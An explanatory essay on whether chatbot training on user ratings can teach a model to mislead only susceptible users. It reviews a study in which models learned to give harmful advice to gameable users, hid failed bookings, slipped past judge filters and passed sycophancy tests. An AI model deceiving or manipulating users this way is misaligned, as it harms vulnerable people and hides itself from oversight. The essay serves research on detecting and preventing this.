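# Whether user feedback can teach deployed chatbots to mislead only susceptible users

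## The training loop and what targeting a user would require

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text a small piece at a time. Their developers train them further to act as assistants, partly by using people's judgements of their replies. Some of these judgements come from users, who can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users do not all reward the same things, so their ratings may teach a chatbot to please them in ways its developer never wanted.

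Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into opening a café, and both give the same figures, which show that the café would lose money. The first hopes to hear that his plan is sound and would give a thumbs-up to a reply that said so. The second wants to find the flaw before she signs a lease and would give the same reply a thumbs-down. Could a chatbot learn from such ratings to reassure him falsely and tell her the truth? In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) got language models to learn this kind of behaviour from simulated users. There is no public evidence so far that a deployed assistant has learned it, and it is unclear whether the feedback used to train real chatbots contains enough information about individual users for them to learn it.

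### How ratings reach the model

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described what it does after that for ChatGPT. It fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal replies, which people or existing models have written. Then it applies reinforcement learning, which is a loop:

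1. The developer gives the model a prompt.
2. The model writes replies to it.
3. Several reward signals score each reply.
4. An update to the model's internal numbers makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The model inside this loop, called the policy, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible reply y, given all the text x the model is given. The chatbot chooses its reply partly at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. The loop depends on that randomness because it can only reinforce replies the policy has produced.

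Scoring is the most important part of the training loop here. OpenAI says it tries to reward, among other things, answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for model behaviour, and that users like. It adds that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour.

Some of the scores are based on the judgments of paid raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Workers cannot judge every reply the policy writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, to predict how a person would rate a reply, and use its predictions as scores. A reward model trained on paid workers' judgments is a rater reward model. These workers are usually not the user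 in the conversation they judge.

Other scores come from AI graders, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Developers can also score replies specifically for flattery. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

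A developer can train a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and similar reactions, or train the policy directly on conversations that users have rated, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation. OpenAI has confirmed that it added a reward signal based on thumbs data in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.

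Public statements about current models are less definite. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has similar terms. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID, does not combine it with the user's other chats, and may train models on it. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats that users report through the thumbs buttons as possible training data. All three documents describe such training only as a possibility, and none states whether thumbs ratings currently feed a reward signal at either company or how much weight such a signal would have. Only the developers could check.

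### Gameable users, vulnerable users and targeting

Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if harmful means can lead that user to give positive feedback. The first café owner is gameable because he gives a thumbs-up when the chatbot falsely tells him "your plan is sound". A vulnerable user is one in distress or at risk. The two groups overlap, and people often confuse them, but neither implies the other. A man who writes a few weeks after his wife's death that he has stopped sleeping is vulnerable, but he is not gameable if he gives soothing phrases a thumbs-down and rewards blunt advice to see a doctor. The café owner is gameable even if he is cheerful, solvent and in good health.

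Targeting means misleading gameable users while treating other users properly. It differs from uniform sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters or agrees with everyone. For example, a chatbot is targeting if it tells only the gameable café owner that the plan is sound, and uniformly sycophantic if it tells both owners.

Let x₁ be everything the model sees in his conversation, x₂ everything it sees in hers, and *f* the falsely reassuring reply. Under uniform sycophancy, the policy's probabilities π(f | x₁) and π(f | x₂) are both high. Under targeting, π(f | x₁) is high but π(f | x₂) is low.

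Under this definition, targeting requires only a reply rule whose output changes with the kind of user, not a plan, a motive or a belief about the user. Training can produce such a rule without anyone intending it, just as a spam filter can learn to flag a phrase that no programmer chose. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when certain cues are present. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, whereas this one would come from ordinary training on feedback.

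Responding differently to different users is not harmful in itself, and developers sometimes train chatbots to do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company trained the model to refuse more readily when dealing with users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI chose that rule, and a flag identified the users it applied to. To target susceptible users, a chatbot would have to learn both whom to treat differently and how from ratings alone, which would require much more informative data.

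### Five conditions

For ratings to teach targeting, five things have to hold together. The sections that follow test them against the evidence.

1. Some users reward misleading replies that other users would mark down.
2. The ratings of those users reach the training data.
3. A cue is visible to the model, meaning anything in the text it sees that helps to tell a gameable user from another.
4. The reward keeps the link between the cue and the rating.
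5. The policy sometimes gives the misleading reply, so that training can reinforce it.

If any of the five conditions fails, ratings cannot teach targeting, though a model could conceivably learn it another way, such as by imitating manipulative dialogue in its pretraining text. If all five hold, targeting earns more reward than being honest with everyone or flattering everyone. Whether training then produces targeting depends on the amount of data and the strength of the signal.

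Williams and colleagues give four reasons why a user might reward a misleading reply. People like to have their views confirmed. They rate a reply at once, before any harm from it has shown. They cannot see everything the chatbot has done, such as whether a booking went through. And a few may reward harmful replies on purpose, to steer the model. Targeting requires a weakness that only some users have, and not all of these reasons describe one. For example, no user can see that a booking failed, so a lie about it would please nearly every user, and the reward would favour lying to all of them.

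Other users' thumbs-down ratings matter too, because they hold the behaviour back elsewhere. A harmless habit in OpenAI's models shows how behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its models with a special reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and that the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, partly because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred.

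So rewarding a behaviour in one context does not by itself confine it to that context. The café case differs because the second owner's thumbs-down would make the chatbot less likely to give false reassurance in conversations like hers. If users like her seldom rate responses, that effect weakens, and the chatbot is more likely to gradually become sycophantic with everyone than to mislead only susceptible users.

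A gameable user's feedback can affect the model only if the user rates a response and the developer doesn't filter out the conversation before training. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the right to use rated conversations, so this can happen in principle, but it is unclear how many gameable users submit ratings that reach the training data.

Targeting requires **a visible cue**, because a policy's response probabilities depend only on the text it receives. If x₁ and x₂ are the same text, π(f | x₁) and π(f | x₂) are the same number, and no reward can separate them. If the two café owners had typed identical messages with nothing before them, the chatbot could only have treated them alike. If he had instead written "everyone else is so negative, you're the only one who gets it" and she had written "tell me what I'm missing", the difference between the texts would carry information about who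 will reward what. The cue doesn't have to be a name or an account number, or even be reliable, as long as it is more common among gameable users than among others.

Current chatbots can infer some things about a user's state from text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise signs of distress. Distress indicates vulnerability, but recognising it is not enough to identify which users would reward a comforting falsehood with positive feedback.

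**The reward must stay linked to the cue.** Even a plain cue is useless if the scores ignore it. Suppose the developer removes the earlier messages, so the reward model receives only the café question and the reply. The line about negative people is now hidden context, because it still influences the rating but isn't available to the reward model. His thumbs-up and her thumbs-down then look like disagreement about the same case, and the reward model learns roughly their average. Keeping the link preserves a user-conditional signal, meaning that which reply earns more reward depends on the kind of user, and the reward model can tie that difference to a cue.

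The signal also has to outweigh the rest of the reward. Suppose the developer gives weight w to a user-reaction score and 1 − w to all other scores together. Let g be the amount by which false reassurance beats honesty on the user score when the cue is present, and d the amount by which it loses on the other scores. False reassurance then pays with the gameable user only if

w · g > (1 − w) · d, that is, if w > d / (g + d).

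With the made-up values g = 0.6 and d = 0.6, the user score would need more than half of the total weight. If the misleading reply is a subtle omission that paid raters and AI graders mostly miss, so that d falls to 0.1, a weight of about 0.14 is enough. Other reward signals therefore protect well against crude flattery but much less well against misleading replies that look reasonable. With the second café owner, both terms count against false reassurance, so the honest reply scores higher at any weight.

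Feedback can reinforce a misleading reply only if the model produces one, and safety training makes such replies rare. If 2% of a million rated conversations come from gameable users, and the model misleads once in a thousand replies, there would be 20,000 × 0.001 = 20 rated examples of a gameable user receiving a misleading reply, spread over every subject people talk about. These figures are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each of them.

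A reward model loosens the constraint because it can score replies that no user has rated. The developer can draw many fresh replies to the same stored prompt. If the reward model has learned from milder cases that users who show a certain cue like agreement, it may give a high score to a reply that goes further. The rarity of such replies is then less of an obstacle than the small count suggests. Williams and colleagues started from a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well in most of their settings. They added no method for finding bad replies, but random sampling still produced enough of them for training to reinforce.

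## How a model learned to target users in the laboratory

In at least one experiment, which used simulated users, a language model learned from ratings to target users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues released this study, introduced above, as the preprint *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and also ran their basic experiments on three Gemma-2 models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All four models are small and date from 2024, so the experiment does not show whether the much larger models behind current chatbots would learn the same thing as easily.

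The researchers tested targeting in a setting they call therapy-talk. A user with a problem such as smoking, gambling, overspending or anger writes to a therapy chatbot, the chatbot replies once, and the user rates the reply. Language models played the users throughout.

### One round of training

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the user profiles: 3,200 of gameable users and 3,200 of other users for each of twelve problems, or 76,800 in all. Each profile gives a name, an age, a job, a short history, two habits of thought and some character traits, and is followed by a message of a few sentences to the chatbot. For gameable users, the researchers asked for traits implying that the patient was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easy to convince. For the others, they asked for a patient who "is independent and can make decisions on their own". The model being trained received the profile with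 the message, presented as notes from earlier conversations, much as a commercial chatbot with a memory feature would.

A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and scored the reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions depended on the type of user. In the overspending conversations, for example, a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while a non-gameable user would like it to advise against overspending. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by how likely the simulated user was to give it. If 7 and 8 each had a probability of one half, the reply's score was 7.5.

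The researchers set up the training so that gameable users would reward the model for misleading them. They tested whether the model would learn to mislead them, and whether it would mislead only those users.

Real users give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, or no feedback at all, and language models were very bad at imitating such sparse feedback. The researchers instead ranked the conversations by score, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. In most runs, they sampled 160 profiles per environment in each round, with one conversation for each profile, so each environment supplied ten positive and ten negative examples per round.

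These examples trained the policy through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for unpaired feedback. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same prompt. A user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one reply, and KTO needs only that reply and its label. For a reply y to a text x, let

r = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

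where π₀ is a frozen reference copy of the policy π. If the update has made the reply more likely, r is positive. Let z be an estimate of how far the policy has moved away from the reference copy in general. Leaving aside the weights that balance the two kinds of example, KTO changes the policy so as to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up reply, and σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down reply.

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The researchers mostly used β = 0.1. With z at zero, a thumbs-up reply contributes 0.5 when r is 0 and about 0.73 when r is 10. An r of 10 means the whole reply has become about 22,000 times as likely, but in a 200-word reply this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each word. Beyond that point the curve flattens, so making the same reply even more likely adds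 less and less.

The formulas have no separate term for the type of user because the user's profile is already part of x. In each round, the researchers trained the policy on one pass through the labelled examples, then had the updated policy reply to new users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

KTO itself probably did not cause what followed. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the best-rated conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

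### Two per cent of users

The researchers first made every user gameable, in therapy-talk and three other settings. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In therapy-talk, the model encouraged a chef who had once overdosed on heroin to take "a small hit" before a critic's visit. In the second setting, a booking tool always failed without the user seeing it, so the model learned to tell users their bookings had succeeded. In the third, it played down the risks to users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. In the fourth, it agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

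Many people in therapy value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues considered an entirely gameable population unrealistic for therapy-talk and mixed gameable users with non-gameable ones. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

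A small difference in a user's profile could change the policy's response. In one example, Mateo, a 35-year-old restaurant owner, has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and asks for help with his anger. The researchers wrote two versions of his profile that were identical, including his message, except for one description. In the first, he is receptive to feedback and willing to explore the causes. In the second, he is open to the chatbot's suggestions and believes that its advice is infallible. The policy praised the first Mateo for recognising the harm and offered to look for its roots with him. It told the second that his staff and family were "weak and incompetent" and that his wife should be more submissive. The researchers built this pair for illustration. In training, the profiles of the two groups were entirely different, so the policy had to pick out the relevant traits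 from many irrelevant details.

In a further check with a minimal user profile, a user who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it, and the policy advised strongly against it. When the researchers added two character traits, dependence on the chatbot's guidance and a tendency to take its words as absolute truth, the policy recommended the drug. Asked in general terms whether recommending substance use is ever excusable, it answered that it never is, so an auditor who relied on such questions would have found nothing wrong.

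Williams and colleagues also asked the policy to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done in training. It usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. Even with a profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, only one of 20 sampled replies advised against the drug. A few scratchpads described exploiting the user's dependence. The researchers compare the usual pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people find justifications for what they are already inclined to do. The scratchpads are weak evidence about whether the model was planning, because the prompt repeatedly pressed it for the root of its motivation, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its reply. The difference in its behaviour towards the two kinds of user is much firmer evidence, and is enough to meet the earlier definition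 of targeting.

### Changing the cue

Explicitly describing a user as gullible is close to labeling them gameable, and Williams and colleagues worried that this had made the task too easy. They ran four variants of therapy-talk in which half the users were gameable and the policy had to distinguish them from the rest in some other way.

The first variant had no memory notes, but the messages still made the user's type fairly clear. One smoker, with a baby due in a few months, wrote that he wanted to quit for good. Another, going through a breakup, asked whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. But the messages distinguished users largely by showing which answer they wanted, so a policy could do well just by giving that answer. This is close to ordinary sycophancy, except that it does not target users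 who ask for honesty.

The second variant also had no notes, and its messages revealed less about which type of user had written them. Users of both types made excuses for gambling or overspending, and both might end by asking what the harm was. The policy struggled to distinguish them after a single message but had no trouble with two turns of conversation. A cue that is missing from a user's first message can therefore come from their response to the chatbot's first reply.

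In the third variant, both types of user opened with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It learned the harmful behaviour easily, but with such poor cues it often misjudged the user. Its conversations were harmful 75% of the time with gameable users and 20% of the time with users who would punish a harmful reply. The 75% may be near the maximum. The researchers estimate that their measure of harm could reach only about 85% when the judge model did not know that a user was gullible, because it then did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful.

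The fourth variant brought back the notes, but the only difference between gameable users and the others was their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. One profile mentioned a lucky red armband, and another mentioned a blue stress ball. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that safety training may make a model more careful with users described as gullible, so that it tries fewer harmful replies on them than on users distinguished only by a favourite colour.

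The result with colours shows that the policy needed only a correlation between the cue and the rating, not an understanding of why the cue predicted the rating. But the correlation in this experiment was perfect, and few traits in real conversations would separate users so cleanly.

An equal mix of users also makes a weak cue more useful. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the conversation so far. Suppose that a misleading reply earns a more than an honest one if the user is gameable, and b less if not. Misleading the user then pays on average if

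q · a > (1 − q) · b.

If a and b are equal, q must exceed one half. When half of all users are gameable, a cue only has to be slightly more common among them than among others. When 2% are gameable, it has to be more than 49 times as common among them, since there are 49 other users for each gameable one. Traits that Claude wrote for only one of the two groups could meet that threshold. An ambiguous remark about gambling probably would not, though several remarks over a long conversation might.

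Williams and colleagues expect the figures of 75% and 20% to change with the share of gameable users, because a policy that is unsure of a user's type does best by treating the user as the more common type. In the main result, gameable users were rare but their traits were explicit. The variants used subtler or arbitrary cues, but with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. These results therefore don't establish that a policy can learn to target a rare group from subtle cues, which is the case closest to a real product.

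### Safety data and judge models

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on user feedback. One was to add safety data to every round of training. They took pairs of replies from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, and labelled the reply judged better in each pair as positive and the other as negative. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk.

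A likely explanation is that the safety data trained the policy to behave well on general prompts but contained few or no examples of an honest reply being preferred in a conversation with a gullible user like Mateo. In those conversations, the simulated user's ratings still favored dishonest replies.

The other approach was to filter the training data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they were used as positive examples. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

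In therapy-talk and the political setting, the judge detected and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline replies that the judge classified as acceptable. The more indulgent of these still earned higher ratings, so the policy kept becoming more indulgent. Deleting the worst examples from feedback data may therefore not be enough, because the remaining examples can still reward a model for moving towards harmful behaviour.

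In the booking setting, the judge missed the problem, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error counted as deception. Filtering stopped the policy from claiming false bookings, but the policy learned another way to avoid admitting the error. For example, a user who wanted a weekend pass to a film festival had mentioned that subtitles might be tiring. After the tool failed, the policy agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. This let the policy avoid reporting a failure that the user would have marked down, though the reply looks like considerate advice when read alone.

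Both approaches were weaker than a developer's full set of safeguards. The judge was a small model, and the researchers used it to select training examples, not to block harmful replies in live conversations. The filtered runs also used only gameable users, so they measure how well filtering prevents harm in general, but not how it would affect a policy that misleads one user in fifty.

### Why the sycophancy tests missed the 2% case

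Williams and colleagues ran their trained policies through three standard tests, on all of which higher scores are worse. In the first, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes, and the score measures how far the hint changes its accuracy. In the second, the model gives feedback on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem, and the score measures whether the feedback becomes more positive when the user expresses an opinion about the work or claims to have written it. In the third, the model completes unfinished sentences, and the score is how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

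| Policy | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with HH-RLHF safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The policy that had learned to target 2% of users scored very slightly better on the tests than the original model. It gave harmful replies when the prompt included notes about a dependent patient. The quiz questions had no such notes, so the policy answered them as it would answer users it did not target. Giving the same tests to more people, or adding more quiz questions, would not have revealed the targeting.

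The last row of the table is more troubling because safety data improved all three scores, yet most of the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk remained. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The harmful habits carried over easily to problems that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a policy trained to give harmful advice in the third setting lied consistently about bookings. The tests did not resemble the situations in which the policies misbehaved.

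A judge model could recognise the overt harm in therapy-talk when it read conversations like those used in training. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting outputs from the training distribution, with the same kinds of user and request as in training. The developer has those conversations, but outside testers generally do not. They would have to guess which cue triggers the harmful behaviour, and would probably not think to compare users who like red with users who like blue.

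### How the laboratory differed from a product

Several features of the experiment made targeting easier to learn than it would be from a real chatbot's ratings. The simulated users scored every conversation on a fine scale, and the researchers could pick the highest- and lowest-scored conversations from a complete set. The users also came in two distinct types that wanted opposite things, whereas a real person may want flattery about a business plan and bluntness about a rash.

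Each round trained the policy on simulated users' ratings of its latest replies. Once one update had made the policy slightly more indulgent, the next could make it more so. A developer who retrains only occasionally repeats this cycle much more slowly.

In the main runs, the reward consisted only of the simulated user's rating and a small penalty for length. This corresponds to a weight w of 1 in the inequality from the previous section, at which misleading a gameable user increases the reward if it raises that user's rating at all. The policy was also trained on these ratings directly, without a reward model trained on many people's feedback, which might have blurred the difference between the two types of user.

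Learning was also harder because the model started out safety-trained, the method relied on random sampling, and the model never saw the same profile twice. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods, especially ones that explore more widely, to make the manipulation more effective. That is plausible if the reward stays the same, but a stronger method would be just as effective at following any competing reward for honesty.

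The paper leaves unclear whether the researchers ranked all conversations together during selection or ranked those with gameable users separately, which could matter a great deal for the 2% result. They count the two types of user as separate sub-environments in therapy-talk and sample 160 profiles "per environment", which is consistent with separate ranking but does not establish it. The published code should show which method they used.

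If gameable users' conversations were ranked separately, the best-rated sixteenth would always enter the training data as thumbs-up. Even if every reply had disappointed these users, the least disappointing honest reply would earn a positive label. Real users who dislike every reply give no thumbs-up at all, so a separate ranking would consistently train the model towards indulgence in a way that feedback in a real product might not.

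A joint ranking would not necessarily exclude gameable users. At the start of training, the policy gives mostly honest replies, which these users rate poorly. They make up only 2% of users, so all their conversations could fit in the bottom sixteenth (about 6%). Their thumbs-down labels would then make honest replies less likely for users with similar profiles, and any indulgent reply that appeared could rank in the top group. Targeting could still emerge this way, but it would depend more on chance early in training.

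Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and harmful actions that reliably leave the user feeling good. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it occurs. They also argue that the simulated users need not resemble most people. If a model can learn to target users when only 2% of them reward harmful replies, the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would do the same.

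This is a good answer to the objection that most people don't want a chatbot to encourage their addictions, but it doesn't show whether the other conditions for targeting hold in a product.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something terrible came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. One was an app from Chai Research, which had described training its chatbots to keep users engaged. In 2023 a widow said that her husband had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on the app. The researchers find the published screenshots consistent with the behaviour of their own trained models, and suggest that engagement training could have contributed. But the screenshots come from one man's conversations, so they cannot show whether the chatbot targeted him or would have encouraged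 any user in the same way.

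## When pooled, anonymous ratings can still teach targeting

Anthropic unlinks rated conversations from users' IDs, which makes it harder to trace a rating to a person but doesn't rule out targeting. Williams and colleagues' policy learned which kinds of text went with a thumbs-up for a harmful reply, rather than which individuals were gameable. Removing the ID leaves that kind of text in the data.

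### What training on ratings rewards

Let r be the rating of a reply, 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Suppose the model receives the same text x in conversations with many users, or texts so similar that it treats them alike. Some of these users would approve of a reply y and others would not. Once the developer pools their ratings, training depends on the share of approvals, E[r | x, y], which is the average rating of y given the visible text x.

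The policy gives reply y with probability π(y | x), so its average rating in these conversations is

Σ π(y | x) · E[r | x, y], summed over all possible replies y.

The sum grows when the policy moves probability from replies with a low average rating to replies with a high one. Training on ratings pushes the policy in that direction.

The type of user affects this average in only one way. Let q(x) be the share of gameable users among the people whose conversations read like x. Let G(y) be the average rating that gameable users give reply y, and N(y) the average that other users give it. For simplicity, suppose that these two averages are the same in every conversation. Then

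E[r | x, y] = q(x) · G(y) + (1 − q(x)) · N(y).

The formula contains no ID. If two conversations have the same q(x), a given reply earns the same average rating in both, however different the people are. If something in the text raises q(x), the reward moves towards what gameable users approve of. (If gameable users rate more often than others, q(x) is their share of the ratings, which is then larger than their share of the users.)

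Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this kind of training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Write R(x, y) for the reward, here the average rating E[r | x, y], and π₀ for the policy before training. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

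π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(k · R(x, y)) / Z(x),

where k measures how hard the training optimises and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a falsely reassuring reply f and a candid reply c, it follows that

π(f | x) / π(c | x) = [π₀(f | x) / π₀(c | x)] · exp(k · [R(x, f) − R(x, c)]).

The last factor depends on the conversation, so the same training run can make false reassurance more likely in one conversation and less likely in another, if the ratings differ in that way. The text x can be a whole dialogue, so a remark from ten messages earlier can also change the factor. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit any set of probabilities, which real training only approximates.

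### What averaging hides

A reward model averages over hidden context, meaning the influences on a rating that are missing from the model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that what the model learns as a result depends on the form of the feedback.

Paid raters often see two replies and pick the better one. Developers commonly fit scores to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a reply is more likely to win a comparison the further its score exceeds the other's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the replies by their Borda count, a quantity named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a reply a is

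BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a, b), summed over the replies b in A,

where A is the set of possible replies, |A| is their number, and p(a, b) is the probability that a person drawn at random prefers a to b. In words, it is how often the reply wins on average. In any single comparison, a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

When people instead give each reply a numerical score and the developer fits a model by least-squares regression, the model recovers the mean score across the hidden contexts. This can rank replies differently from pairwise learning. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are high-income students who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain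 10 points (the points are invented). Replies that mention the grant then lose four in five comparisons with replies that don't, so pairwise learning ranks them lower. The mean value of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so regression ranks those replies higher.

Thumbs data fit the regression case because each rating applies to a single reply. A reward model that predicts thumbs learns the mean approval, E[r | x, y]. But a thumb is only up or down, so it doesn't record how strongly people feel. If the high-income students press thumbs-down and the low-income students press thumbs-up, the grant information has a mean approval of 20%, and it loses under regression too. The Borda result would apply if the chatbot showed users two replies side by side and asked them to choose.

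Siththaranjan and colleagues also used a public dataset of paid raters' comparisons to measure the effect of hidden context. Raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both.

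They also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply, so a developer can estimate how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. With one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A company could adapt the method to its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to estimate how much of its users' disagreement the visible text does not explain.

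Both the Borda result and the regression result concern information that is missing from the input. A student's income is hidden only as long as nothing in her messages hints at it. If she writes that her mother cleans offices and that she can't see how to pay for tuition, the reward model can average over students who write such things, and most of them want to hear about the grant. It can also average over users who make remarks like the first café owner's about negative people, and those users may well reward false reassurance more often than others do. A developer who wants the chatbot to serve the student well has to let the reward depend on such remarks, which also makes targeting possible.

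### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of false reassurance 90% of the time and of candour 40% of the time. Other users approve of false reassurance 20% of the time and of candour 60% of the time. The table gives the expected approval under three reply rules.

| Reply rule | Gameable users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
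| Candour with everyone | 40% | 60% | 59.6% |
| False reassurance for everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| False reassurance for gameable users only | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Without a cue to which users are gameable, the policy must treat everyone alike, and candour gets much higher approval on average. Perfect targeting raises that average by only one percentage point, so a developer who watched overall approval could easily miss it. Training can still teach targeting because the gain is concentrated in the few conversations where the text makes it clear that the user is gameable. In those conversations, false reassurance earns 50 points more than candour.

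When a cue is less certain, false reassurance produces a gain on average only if the chance q that the user is gameable exceeds 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%. This follows from the inequality in the previous section, because false reassurance gains 50 points if the user is gameable and loses 40 if not.

Before any cue, the odds that a user is gameable are 2 to 98. Reaching the threshold odds of 4 to 5 means multiplying them by about 39. By Bayes' rule, a cue does this only if it is about 39 times as likely to appear among gameable users as among others.

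Suppose 20% of gameable users write a certain phrase at some point, and 0.5% of other users do. Gameable users are then 40 times more likely to write it, which is just enough for targeting to raise approval. But other users are so numerous that they still make up 55% of the people who write the phrase. A policy that responded to it with false reassurance would mislead more users who dislike the reassurance than users who like it, and would raise approval in those conversations by only about half a percentage point.

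Several weaker cues can add up. If three cues are independent within each type of user, and each is 3.5 times as likely among gameable users as among others, then all three together are about 43 times as likely. Real cues overlap, though. People who say that others are negative may also say that only the chatbot understands them, so the second remark adds less information than the first. Long conversations leave more room for separate cues, such as those that partly revealed which users were gameable in the laboratory when their opening messages were identical.

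### How many ratings it would take

The training data must also contain enough ratings to distinguish the difference from chance. About 11 ratings from gameable users for each kind of reply would usually be enough to detect a gap of 50 points. If these users supply 2% of all ratings, that means about 1,100 ratings in total.

Subtler manipulation is harder to detect. Suppose that gameable users approve of a misleading reply 65% of the time and of a candid one 60% of the time. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of ratings needed for each kind of reply:

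n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The two kinds of reply together need 2,940 ratings from gameable users. At a 2% share, that means about 147,000 ratings in all.

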